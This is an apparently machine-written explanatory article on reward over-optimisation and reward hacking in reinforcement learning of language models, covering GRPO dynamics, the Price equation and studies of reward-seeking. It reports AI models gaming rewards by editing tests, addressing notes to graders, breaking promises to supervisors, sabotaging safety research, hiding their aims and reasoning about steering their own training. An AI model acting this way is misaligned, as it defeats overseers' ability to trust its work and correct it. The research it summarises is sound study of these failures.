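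The true reward falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. As an example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after the extra words have stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

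Collecting new comparisons during training should help, because the reward model learns from the policy's current answers. Under the policy-gradient formula, splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b d ln k to the gain. In the example, four rounds would add 2.5 to the original gain of 1.8. This calculation assumes a and b stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

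Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on the comparisons. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers beat the human-written ones in the dataset. The policy-gradient formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

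A more accurate grader reduces over-optimisation but does not end it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria, and a panel of stronger graders served as the reference. The weaker training grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Training with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, led to less hacking, but the panel still rejected a notable share of the criteria that this grader marked as newly satisfied.

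The same pattern can appear late in training runs that use automatic checks. *ARMOR* (2026) addresses runs where the training reward keeps rising while validation accuracy collapses.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their formula, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the KL budget K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, whichever is smaller. The KL budget is the policy's maximum allowed divergence from the reference model.

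In their mathematical model, the true rewards of all possible answers come independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, and the comparisons are the only information about the rewards. The gain over the reference model is then at most

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof handles the two limits separately. For the KL budget, a standard inequality implies that changing the policy can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest bound, σ√(2K).

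In the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about answers outside these comparisons, so choosing one of them brings no expected gain. At best, the policy picks the answer with the highest reward among about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives the formula.

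A simple strategy achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of this upper bound when the KL budget and the amount of data are large. The first step is to choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. The second step, for each prompt, is to draw as many suitable answers at random as the budget allows and give the highest-ranked one.

The limit depends on a logarithm, so extra data raises it slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.6 to 4.2 and the useful KL budget from 6.4 to 8.7. Beyond that budget the bound stays flat, which explains why gains stop but not why the true reward falls. The strategy in the proof relies on a proxy that correctly accounts for its own uncertainty, whereas a real reward model can be confidently wrong.

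Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy, with error-free labels and best-of-n sampling, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for the square root of M, and 57.1% for M. Across all model sizes, noise levels and methods, the formula explained 94.7% to 99.2%.

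The experiment gives strong evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, and weaker evidence for the square root. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but could not distinguish it from the plain logarithm for the smallest.

These tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt that approximates the KL-penalised optimum, rather than training a policy. Both methods are limited to answers the reference model produced. A policy-gradient run can learn to produce answers that would almost never appear in such a sample. The proxy may be much less accurate on those answers, so the run could peak earlier than the formula suggests.

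### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty protects against a flawed reward only if a policy has to move far from the reference model to earn a very high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a policy doesn't have to move far when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any average score you choose, some policy then achieves it while staying as close to the reference model as you like.

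To build such a policy, take the reference model and raise the total probability of all answers that score above a threshold t to c/t. These answers alone contribute at least c to the average reward. If the reference model exceeds the threshold with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × ln((c/t)/q)

The table shows the divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, q = 1/t³, and a light tail, q = exp(−t).

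| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more. The divergence this requires is always about 10 with a light tail, but with a heavy tail it shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time, so its true reward is almost unchanged unless the rare answers are extraordinarily good or bad.

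The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. In the last row, the reference model gives a high-scoring answer once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so a policy-gradient run would be very unlikely to ever sample one. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of them. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only modestly high scores, all for sequences that were extremely unlikely under the chat model. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out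 rarer and larger errors.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens. In practice, the errors are probably not independent. If a reward model makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on very good or very bad ones, for example, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers, and selecting for them brings almost no true gain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though open reward models seem to be light-tailed.

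A reward with a fixed maximum can't be heavy-tailed. Most automatic checks give a reward of 0 or 1, so their rewards can't be heavy-tailed, but training can still exploit the checks' mistakes.

### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a coding agent cannot solve a set of tasks, but in one of every 1,000 attempts it edits the tests so that they pass. If GRPO uses groups of 16 attempts, a group with one exploit has an average reward of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.242. The exploit gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 = +3.87, and each failed attempt gets −0.26.

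If each update uses 8,192 rollouts, the exploit appears about eight times, nearly always as the only success in its group. The other 500 or so groups contain only failures and contribute nothing to the update, so the policy learns almost nothing from the batch except to edit the tests.

The exploit has a smaller advantage on tasks the agent can already solve half the time. In a group with eight successes, including the exploit, each success gets an advantage of only +1. Exploits therefore have the greatest advantage on tasks that are impossible or too hard for the agent.

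The exploit's rise looks sudden because its growth accelerates. With GRPO's division, the earlier formula for how long a rare best answer takes to catch up gives the following times for the exploit, in the same units as before.

| Exploit's share of rollouts | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 21.7 |
| 1% to 10% | 7.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 2.7 |
| 50% to 90% | 2.7 |

The exploit appears in less than 1% of rollouts for almost two thirds of the time. When it reaches 1%, a developer who reads 50 random rollouts has only a 39% chance of seeing it, and soon afterwards it dominates. Shared parameters can speed up this rise further, because learning the exploit on one task makes it more likely on others.

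*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows this amplification in a test environment based on an arithmetic game. A model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the program that checks its solution. The researchers measure both the proxy reward (whether the test passes) and the true reward (whether the mathematics is right). Exploits in about 1.2% of the supervised fine-tuning data were enough to introduce the behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the proxy reward then rose while the true reward collapsed.

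How quickly reward hacking rises depends on the training settings. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. The paper introduces a method for predicting the onset before the run starts, so that developers can look for settings that delay hacking without making the model learn the task more slowly.

### When correct answers and exploits compete

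Training can make correct answers and exploits more common at the same time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides a policy's answers into correct ones, exploits that the checker accepts, and rejected ones. The average reward is the combined probability of the first two, so it does not measure how much of that probability comes from exploits.

For example, training might raise correct answers from 20% to 50% and exploits from 1% to 10%. The model has improved at the task, although exploits now make up 17% of accepted answers instead of 5%. If correct answers then fall to 40% while exploits rise to 45%, the average reward increases from 0.60 to 0.85 even though the model is getting worse at the task.

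Under the plain gradient, correct answers can become rarer even though they always earn the full reward. The same thing happened at first to the excellent answer C in the three-answer example. Suppose the policy produces exploits 80% of the time, correct answers 10% and failures 10%, and each kind has a single logit. Correct answers and exploits both have an advantage of +0.1, but the exploit's logit rises eight times as fast, so exploits take probability from correct answers as well as from failures.

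### Random mistakes and shared flaws

Researchers disagree about how readily training amplifies a checker's mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In one, training works despite a good deal of noise in the checker, and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training turns a small amount of hacking into a large amount.

The effect of a checker's mistakes depends largely on whether they are random or systematic. If a checker randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers, each wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.2, while correct answers still earn 1. Without GRPO's normalisation, the average update has the same direction as with a perfect checker and is 0.8 times as large. If the checker instead accepts every program that deletes the tests, deleting them always earns the full reward, and the model can learn to do it.

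A flaw in the reward is more dangerous when it affects many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* found that hacking increased as more prompts shared the same flaw, in three training set-ups and at every learning rate at which training converged. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which shows that it came from shared parameters. The size of the updates also affected whether hacking rose or fell over the whole run.

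Measuring the damage from a faulty reward requires a comparison with an accurate one, because a model's performance can also drop for other reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks governed by explicit rules, so that a program could calculate exactly whether each decision and the reasons for it were right. The researchers built seven faulty checkers, each with an error in one part of the reward calculation, and compared training on a faulty checker with training on the exact reward. Training on one checker that accepted answers it should have rejected reduced the true reward in every replication run, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them. Policies exploited another over-accepting checker even more.

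### From a boat race to frontier models

In the best-known early example, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei described training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

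Similar problems have occurred in the training of commercial language models. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after it noticed signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers. Anthropic restarted training from a version saved before these habits appeared and changed the environments to prevent them from recurring.

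An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also tended to hack rewards, and Anthropic detected this only late in training. The company then built automated monitors, but by spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during the freeze for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

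Anthropic reports that misaligned behaviour comes disproportionately from environments that allow cheating or can't be solved without it. This fits how GRPO calculates advantages, because an exploit's advantage is largest when all the honest attempts fail.

Anthropic also suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious incident, the model kept insisting that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic later assessed this biased reasoning and found no single root cause in training. Such reasoning appeared in reinforcement-learning transcripts but did not become more common during training, so the environments probably did not reward it directly.

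OpenAI has had similar trouble, and according to Fortune (2026), both companies named their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of their problems. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and to pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels according to what they target. The examples in the table illustrate the levels.

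| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features of the answer | Adding caveats to earn a reward for honesty |
| The reasoning behind the answer | Inventing a derivation for a guessed result |
| The grader | Writing comments intended to influence a reviewer |
| The environment | Changing the tests that a program has to pass |

They expect more capable models to move down this list. Better grading of answers helps with the first three levels but offers little protection if the model can alter the tests or records that determine the grade.

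### Training auditors with pointwise and pairwise rewards

The form of the reward also affects how easy it is to exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an *auditor*, a model that questions another model to uncover unwanted behaviour. They began with two *pointwise* rewards, which score each investigation separately.

One auditor was rewarded for how concerning its findings about ordinary production models were, and it learned to pressure those models into confessions. Another received an all-or-nothing reward for investigating models that had a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. It became aggressive and manipulative. Between them, the two rewards taught auditors to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they had not established.

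The researchers then switched to a *pairwise* reward, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and chose the better one. This reward was harder to exploit, probably because the judge could see how the other investigation handled the same evidence, so an alarming finding no longer earned a high score by itself. The judge's preferences are still a proxy, however, so an auditor could learn to exploit any bias that affects the comparison.

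Rosu and Wang found that they had to include harmless models, as well as using the pairwise reward, to keep the false positive rate low. An auditor that always reports a hidden behaviour is never wrong about its existence if every model under investigation has one, but it is wrong half the time if half of them are harmless.

For their best auditor, the researchers used half of each batch for this kind of training. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism score for its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, although the researchers had not optimised realism separately. The auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, changing the framing or scenario to see how the other model responded, instead of pressing it for a confession.

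## How traits spread without being rewarded

Rosu and Wang's auditor became more realistic as a side effect of training. Such side effects are common because an update changes the probability of whole answers, so any trait that tends to occur in the favoured answers also becomes more frequent.

### The Price equation

Let s(a) be an answer's score for some trait, such as 1 if the answer praises the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait is T = Σ p(a) s(a). An update changes the probability of each answer from p(a) to p′(a), and ω(a) = p′(a)/p(a) is the ratio of new to old. The new average is Σ p(a) ω(a) s(a), which is the mean of ω × s over answers from the old policy. The mean of ω is 1, because the new probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the old average therefore leaves the mean of ω × s minus the product of the two means, which is a covariance:

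ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it praises the user more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. An update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answer | Before | Ratio ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with praise | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, without praise | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, with praise | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
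| Wrong, without praise | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Praise rises from 40% to 44% of answers, although it was not a factor in the reward. The covariance is 0.44 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.04, which equals the rise of four percentage points.

Some traits are properties of the network's internal activity, so the same text can get a different score after an update. If the score changes by Δs(a), the new average is the mean of ω × (s + Δs), and the equation gains a second term:

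ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + mean of (ω × Δs)

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how the average of a biological trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derived it for model training. They call the first term *selection* and the second *transmission*. The transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

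For a small step along the natural gradient, which follows the replicator equation, ω is about 1 + step size × (reward − mean reward). The selection term is then the step size times the covariance between the reward and the trait. The selection term is less directly related to this covariance under the plain gradient or when answers share parameters.

### Passengers and shortcuts

Soubki and colleagues use the term *trait hitchhiking* for the rise or fall of a trait that the reward doesn't target. They compare it to a breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred silver foxes for tameness alone, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

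The first test was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden level of quality, which set its chance of earning a reward. Each answer also either had or lacked a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with low quality. The reward changed in the same way in every setting, so a graph of it could not have shown whether the trait was spreading or disappearing.

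The second test used a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical question was (36 + 22) × 6, with four options. The prompt also contained a hint, such as a user's guess. The reward was 1 for the right option and 0 for anything else. The researchers varied how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and also trained models without hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

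To measure how much hints influenced the model, they asked it 512 other questions twice each, with a different wrong hint each time. They compared how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named that option and when the hint named another. The difference between these rates is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, hints had almost no effect by the end of training.

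The success rate of random guessing probably explains the threshold. Answers could have at most 16 tokens, which left little room for working. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time doubles the success rate, while copying one that is right a quarter of the time gains nothing. Hint-following was therefore a useful shortcut during training, whereas the trait in the simulation didn't contribute to reward. The reward function was accurate in both cases. The shortcut was harmful because the training data didn't penalise it enough.

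### Traits inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also tracked the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while GRPO trained it on school mathematics problems. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They scored each feature by its highest activity at any token in an answer.

The experiment used 15 features chosen before training: the five with the strongest positive correlation with reward, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost no correlation. The features were measured at layer 12, and only later layers were trained. A given text therefore always produced the same activity there, which made the transmission term zero.

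Over 20 updates, features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving afterwards. The changes calculated from the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes and a slope of 1.02, so their sizes also matched closely.

This close agreement shows that researchers can estimate the terms of the Price equation well from a limited number of sampled answers. In the hint experiment, too, the estimated total change ended within 0.033 of the measured change on average in every condition. The agreement is not evidence for a theory of training, because the Price equation is an identity and holds for any update, whatever caused it.

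The calculation requires the probabilities from after the update, so it can explain a change but can't predict it. Prediction would also require a theory of how the ratios and their covariance with the trait change from step to step. A trait's correlation with reward before training roughly indicates the direction of change, but the features in this experiment followed different paths even when they started with similar correlations.

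Many of the traits that grow with reward may be harmless. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that most features whose activity rose with the training reward responded to paragraph breaks, new lines, headings and the markers between steps of reasoning. One paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with reward. Much of what the paper's short training runs taught was how to lay out an answer. They greatly increased the share of answers that an automatic check could read and mark as correct, but accuracy under more lenient marking rose only modestly.

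### From accounting to causes

The Price equation combines everything that changes an answer's probability into one ratio. In the hint experiment, it attributes the change to the growing probability of answers that copy the hint, but it doesn't separate the causes of that growth, such as rewards for copying on similar questions and chance in sampling.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026. The paper examines these causes and introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. They want developers to be able to change whatever in the training favours an unwanted trait. Arguments about why traits spread have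 so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers also want measurements that can settle them.

### What a reward reinforces

The longest-running of these arguments is about whether training with rewards produces a model that tries to obtain reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that this doesn't follow from how the algorithms work. In a policy-gradient update, the reward only multiplies the gradient, and the network doesn't receive it as an input. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation need not represent reward.

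*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that collects rubbish. Training may give the robot a simple rule to grab an object when its rubbish detector is active near the centre of its visual field. The rule reliably earns reward, but a robot that follows it isn't pursuing reward.

The *behavioral selection model* explains an AI's behaviour in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it. Patterns gain influence if they lead to behaviour that causes training to strengthen them, and some have an advantage because they are more likely from the start. "Work out what the grader wants and do it" is one pattern among many, but it has an unusual strength because it leads to rewarded behaviour in any environment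 where the AI can guess what the grader wants.

The two accounts are compatible. Turner's argument rules out the claim that reward training must produce a reward-seeker, and the behavioral selection model describes conditions under which it might. How often training meets those conditions is still disputed.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of the patterns that training favours as much as possible. A model could instead aim at something closely tied to reward, such as having its own behaviour reinforced. According to the post, it is far from certain that any such motive will arise. The model's starting point also matters, as it did in Geodesic's toy models. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that training can only evaluate motives that the policy tries out.

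Experiments on how agents generalise also suggest that training history matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Across more than 100 training sequences, salient features strongly influenced the goals the agents appeared to pursue.

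### Why varied training might favour reasoning about reward

A 2026 toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking from more varied training. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about how it will be scored, R the success rate of those attempts, and L the success rate of the others. The average reward is then

pR + (1 − p)L

If R is greater than L, training raises p. But training also raises L, as the model learns habits that suit each environment. Reward-seeking therefore has to become common before those habits work as well as it does.

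Variety helps reward-seeking if reasoning about the grader is useful everywhere and local habits are not. Suppose R stays at 0.8, L starts at 0.2, and the model has to learn local habits separately in each environment, while any change in p carries over fully to all of them. With plain gradient updates, reward-seeking then reaches half of all attempts before L catches up if the number of environments is at least about

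1/(3.9 × starting value of p)

A model that reasons about reward in 0.1% of attempts at the start would need about 260 environments, and one that does so in 0.01% would need about 2,600. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off in more complicated cases. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, a nearly straight line separates runs that end in reward-seeking from runs that don't.

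The toy model's conclusion depends on its assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as other skills. The toy model leaves out penalties for long reasoning, which would discourage thinking about the grader. A sufficiently large language model could also memorise good actions for every environment without representing reward. *Physics of RL* therefore calls for experiments on small language models in which researchers can measure or set these quantities.

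### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader to tell the two apart.

The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. In one set, OpenAI's code grader prefers one style of building lists in Python and the company's leadership prefers another. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader much more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader.

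The documents have to describe the grader and another party as having conflicting preferences, because models can attribute one party's preference to another. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues measure the difference between the copies in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On this scale, a change from 50% to 60% is about the same size as a change from 90% to 93%, so the measure still works for styles that a model uses nearly always or hardly ever.

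The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the researchers think their training only partly overcame this.

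They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies on different documents and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average preference for the grader over each of the other parties increased between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Preferences between the other parties changed less, which makes it less likely that the increase occurred simply because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some other tasks.

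Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Its honesty in the other condition therefore depended heavily on believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar difference appeared in a second scenario, where the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports.

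These results show that reward training can produce the pattern Turner said was not inevitable. They are weaker evidence for the link with variety in *Physics of RL*, because the later checkpoints had more training and the study had no comparable run with fewer environments. The measurements also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other goal.

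Written reasoning alone would be a poor measure of reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in about 30% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, also separates reward-seeking from *metagaming*, any reasoning about oversight that goes beyond the scenario in the prompt. A model can reason about a grader and then ignore its preferences. OpenAI found that by the end of o3's capabilities training, metagaming was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

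Anthropic has also looked for signs of grader awareness in its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is direct evidence that the representation was helping the model earn reward.

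### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model can also pick up a broad tendency from training on a narrow one. The harmful version is called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers first saw it in 2025 in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can have the same effect. They gave a pre-trained Anthropic model information about reward hacks, in synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were exploitable. One hack ended the test program early with an exit code that signals success.

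The model's scores on a range of misalignment tests worsened at about the same time as it learned to hack, but not in runs where it didn't learn to. The researchers also asked the trained model to work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the code for their own study. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage research on preventing reward hacks. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims behind an acceptable answer.

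The comparison between runs is good evidence that learning to hack caused the wider change. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the hacks in advance.

Soubki and colleagues suggest that trait hitchhiking could contribute to emergent misalignment. The Price equation holds for answers to questions about the model's goals, for example, but the coding tasks didn't include those questions and so didn't reward answers to them. The probabilities of those answers could change only through the parameters they share with the coding answers. A plausible explanation is that the model associated cheating with other bad behaviour, so strengthening cheating also strengthened the rest. MacDiarmid and colleagues found support for this explanation. When they told the model in the training prompt that cheating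 was acceptable, cheating led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere.

Learning to hack also seems to make models more sensitive to graders. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. When choosing between two ways of building lists, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged to have learned hacking less thoroughly, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. A narrow hack, such as always skipping difficult tests, needs no reasoning about graders, so the increase suggests that these models had learned something more general.

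### Gains from random rewards

Traits can spread even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

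A random reward has no covariance with any trait, so the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues still saw a gain from random rewards, which disappeared when they removed clipping. They traced it to clipping's bias towards likely tokens, which made the updates favour what the model already tended to do. For example, the Qwen model wrote out its reasoning as Python code, without running it, in about 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards. Its answers were more often right when it did this. In terms of the Price equation, the selection term was positive even though the reward was random.

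Later in 2025, Wu and colleagues replied with a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate fell to zero. The test questions had evidently leaked into its pre-training data, so random updates might have helped it recall answers it had already seen. They then created new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model and random rewards did not.

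The leak makes the 21-point gain unreliable as a measure of better reasoning. It doesn't refute the explanation based on clipping, because recalling memorised solutions was also an existing tendency of the model. Both explanations imply that the result depended on Qwen's pre-training. *Select and Improve* (2026) reached a related conclusion from controlled experiments with accurate rewards. It found that reinforcement learning mainly selected among strategies already in the pre-training data and learned which to use for different problems. Improving the strategies themselves was sometimes secondary.

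### Models that reason about their own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a language model from China, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions in training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

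This kind of reasoning could affect the outcome of training because the policy generates its own training data. Suppose a model has a bad habit that appears in 1% of its answers in ordinary use but only 0.01% when it infers that it is in training. Training then has 100 times fewer chances to penalise the habit, which could survive even if the reward was accurate throughout. The model would have to recognise training reliably and behave differently in it, and occasional passages of reasoning don't establish that GLM-5.3 could do either.

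A model has even more influence when it also grades its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4 does on some tasks. The small model in Zhong's self-reward experiment rated its answers highly even before training. When asked for a rating, it gave a number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9, the maximum. Rating all answers equally high doesn't change a GRPO update, because GRPO subtracts the group average, but rating one kind of answer above the others does.

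Traits can also pass from one model to a later one through supervised fine-tuning on answers the first model generated. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits came largely from the model that had written the fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts and their answers from the data left the traits in place, but keeping the prompts and having a different model answer them eliminated the traits.

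## Training for wanted behaviour with the same update rule

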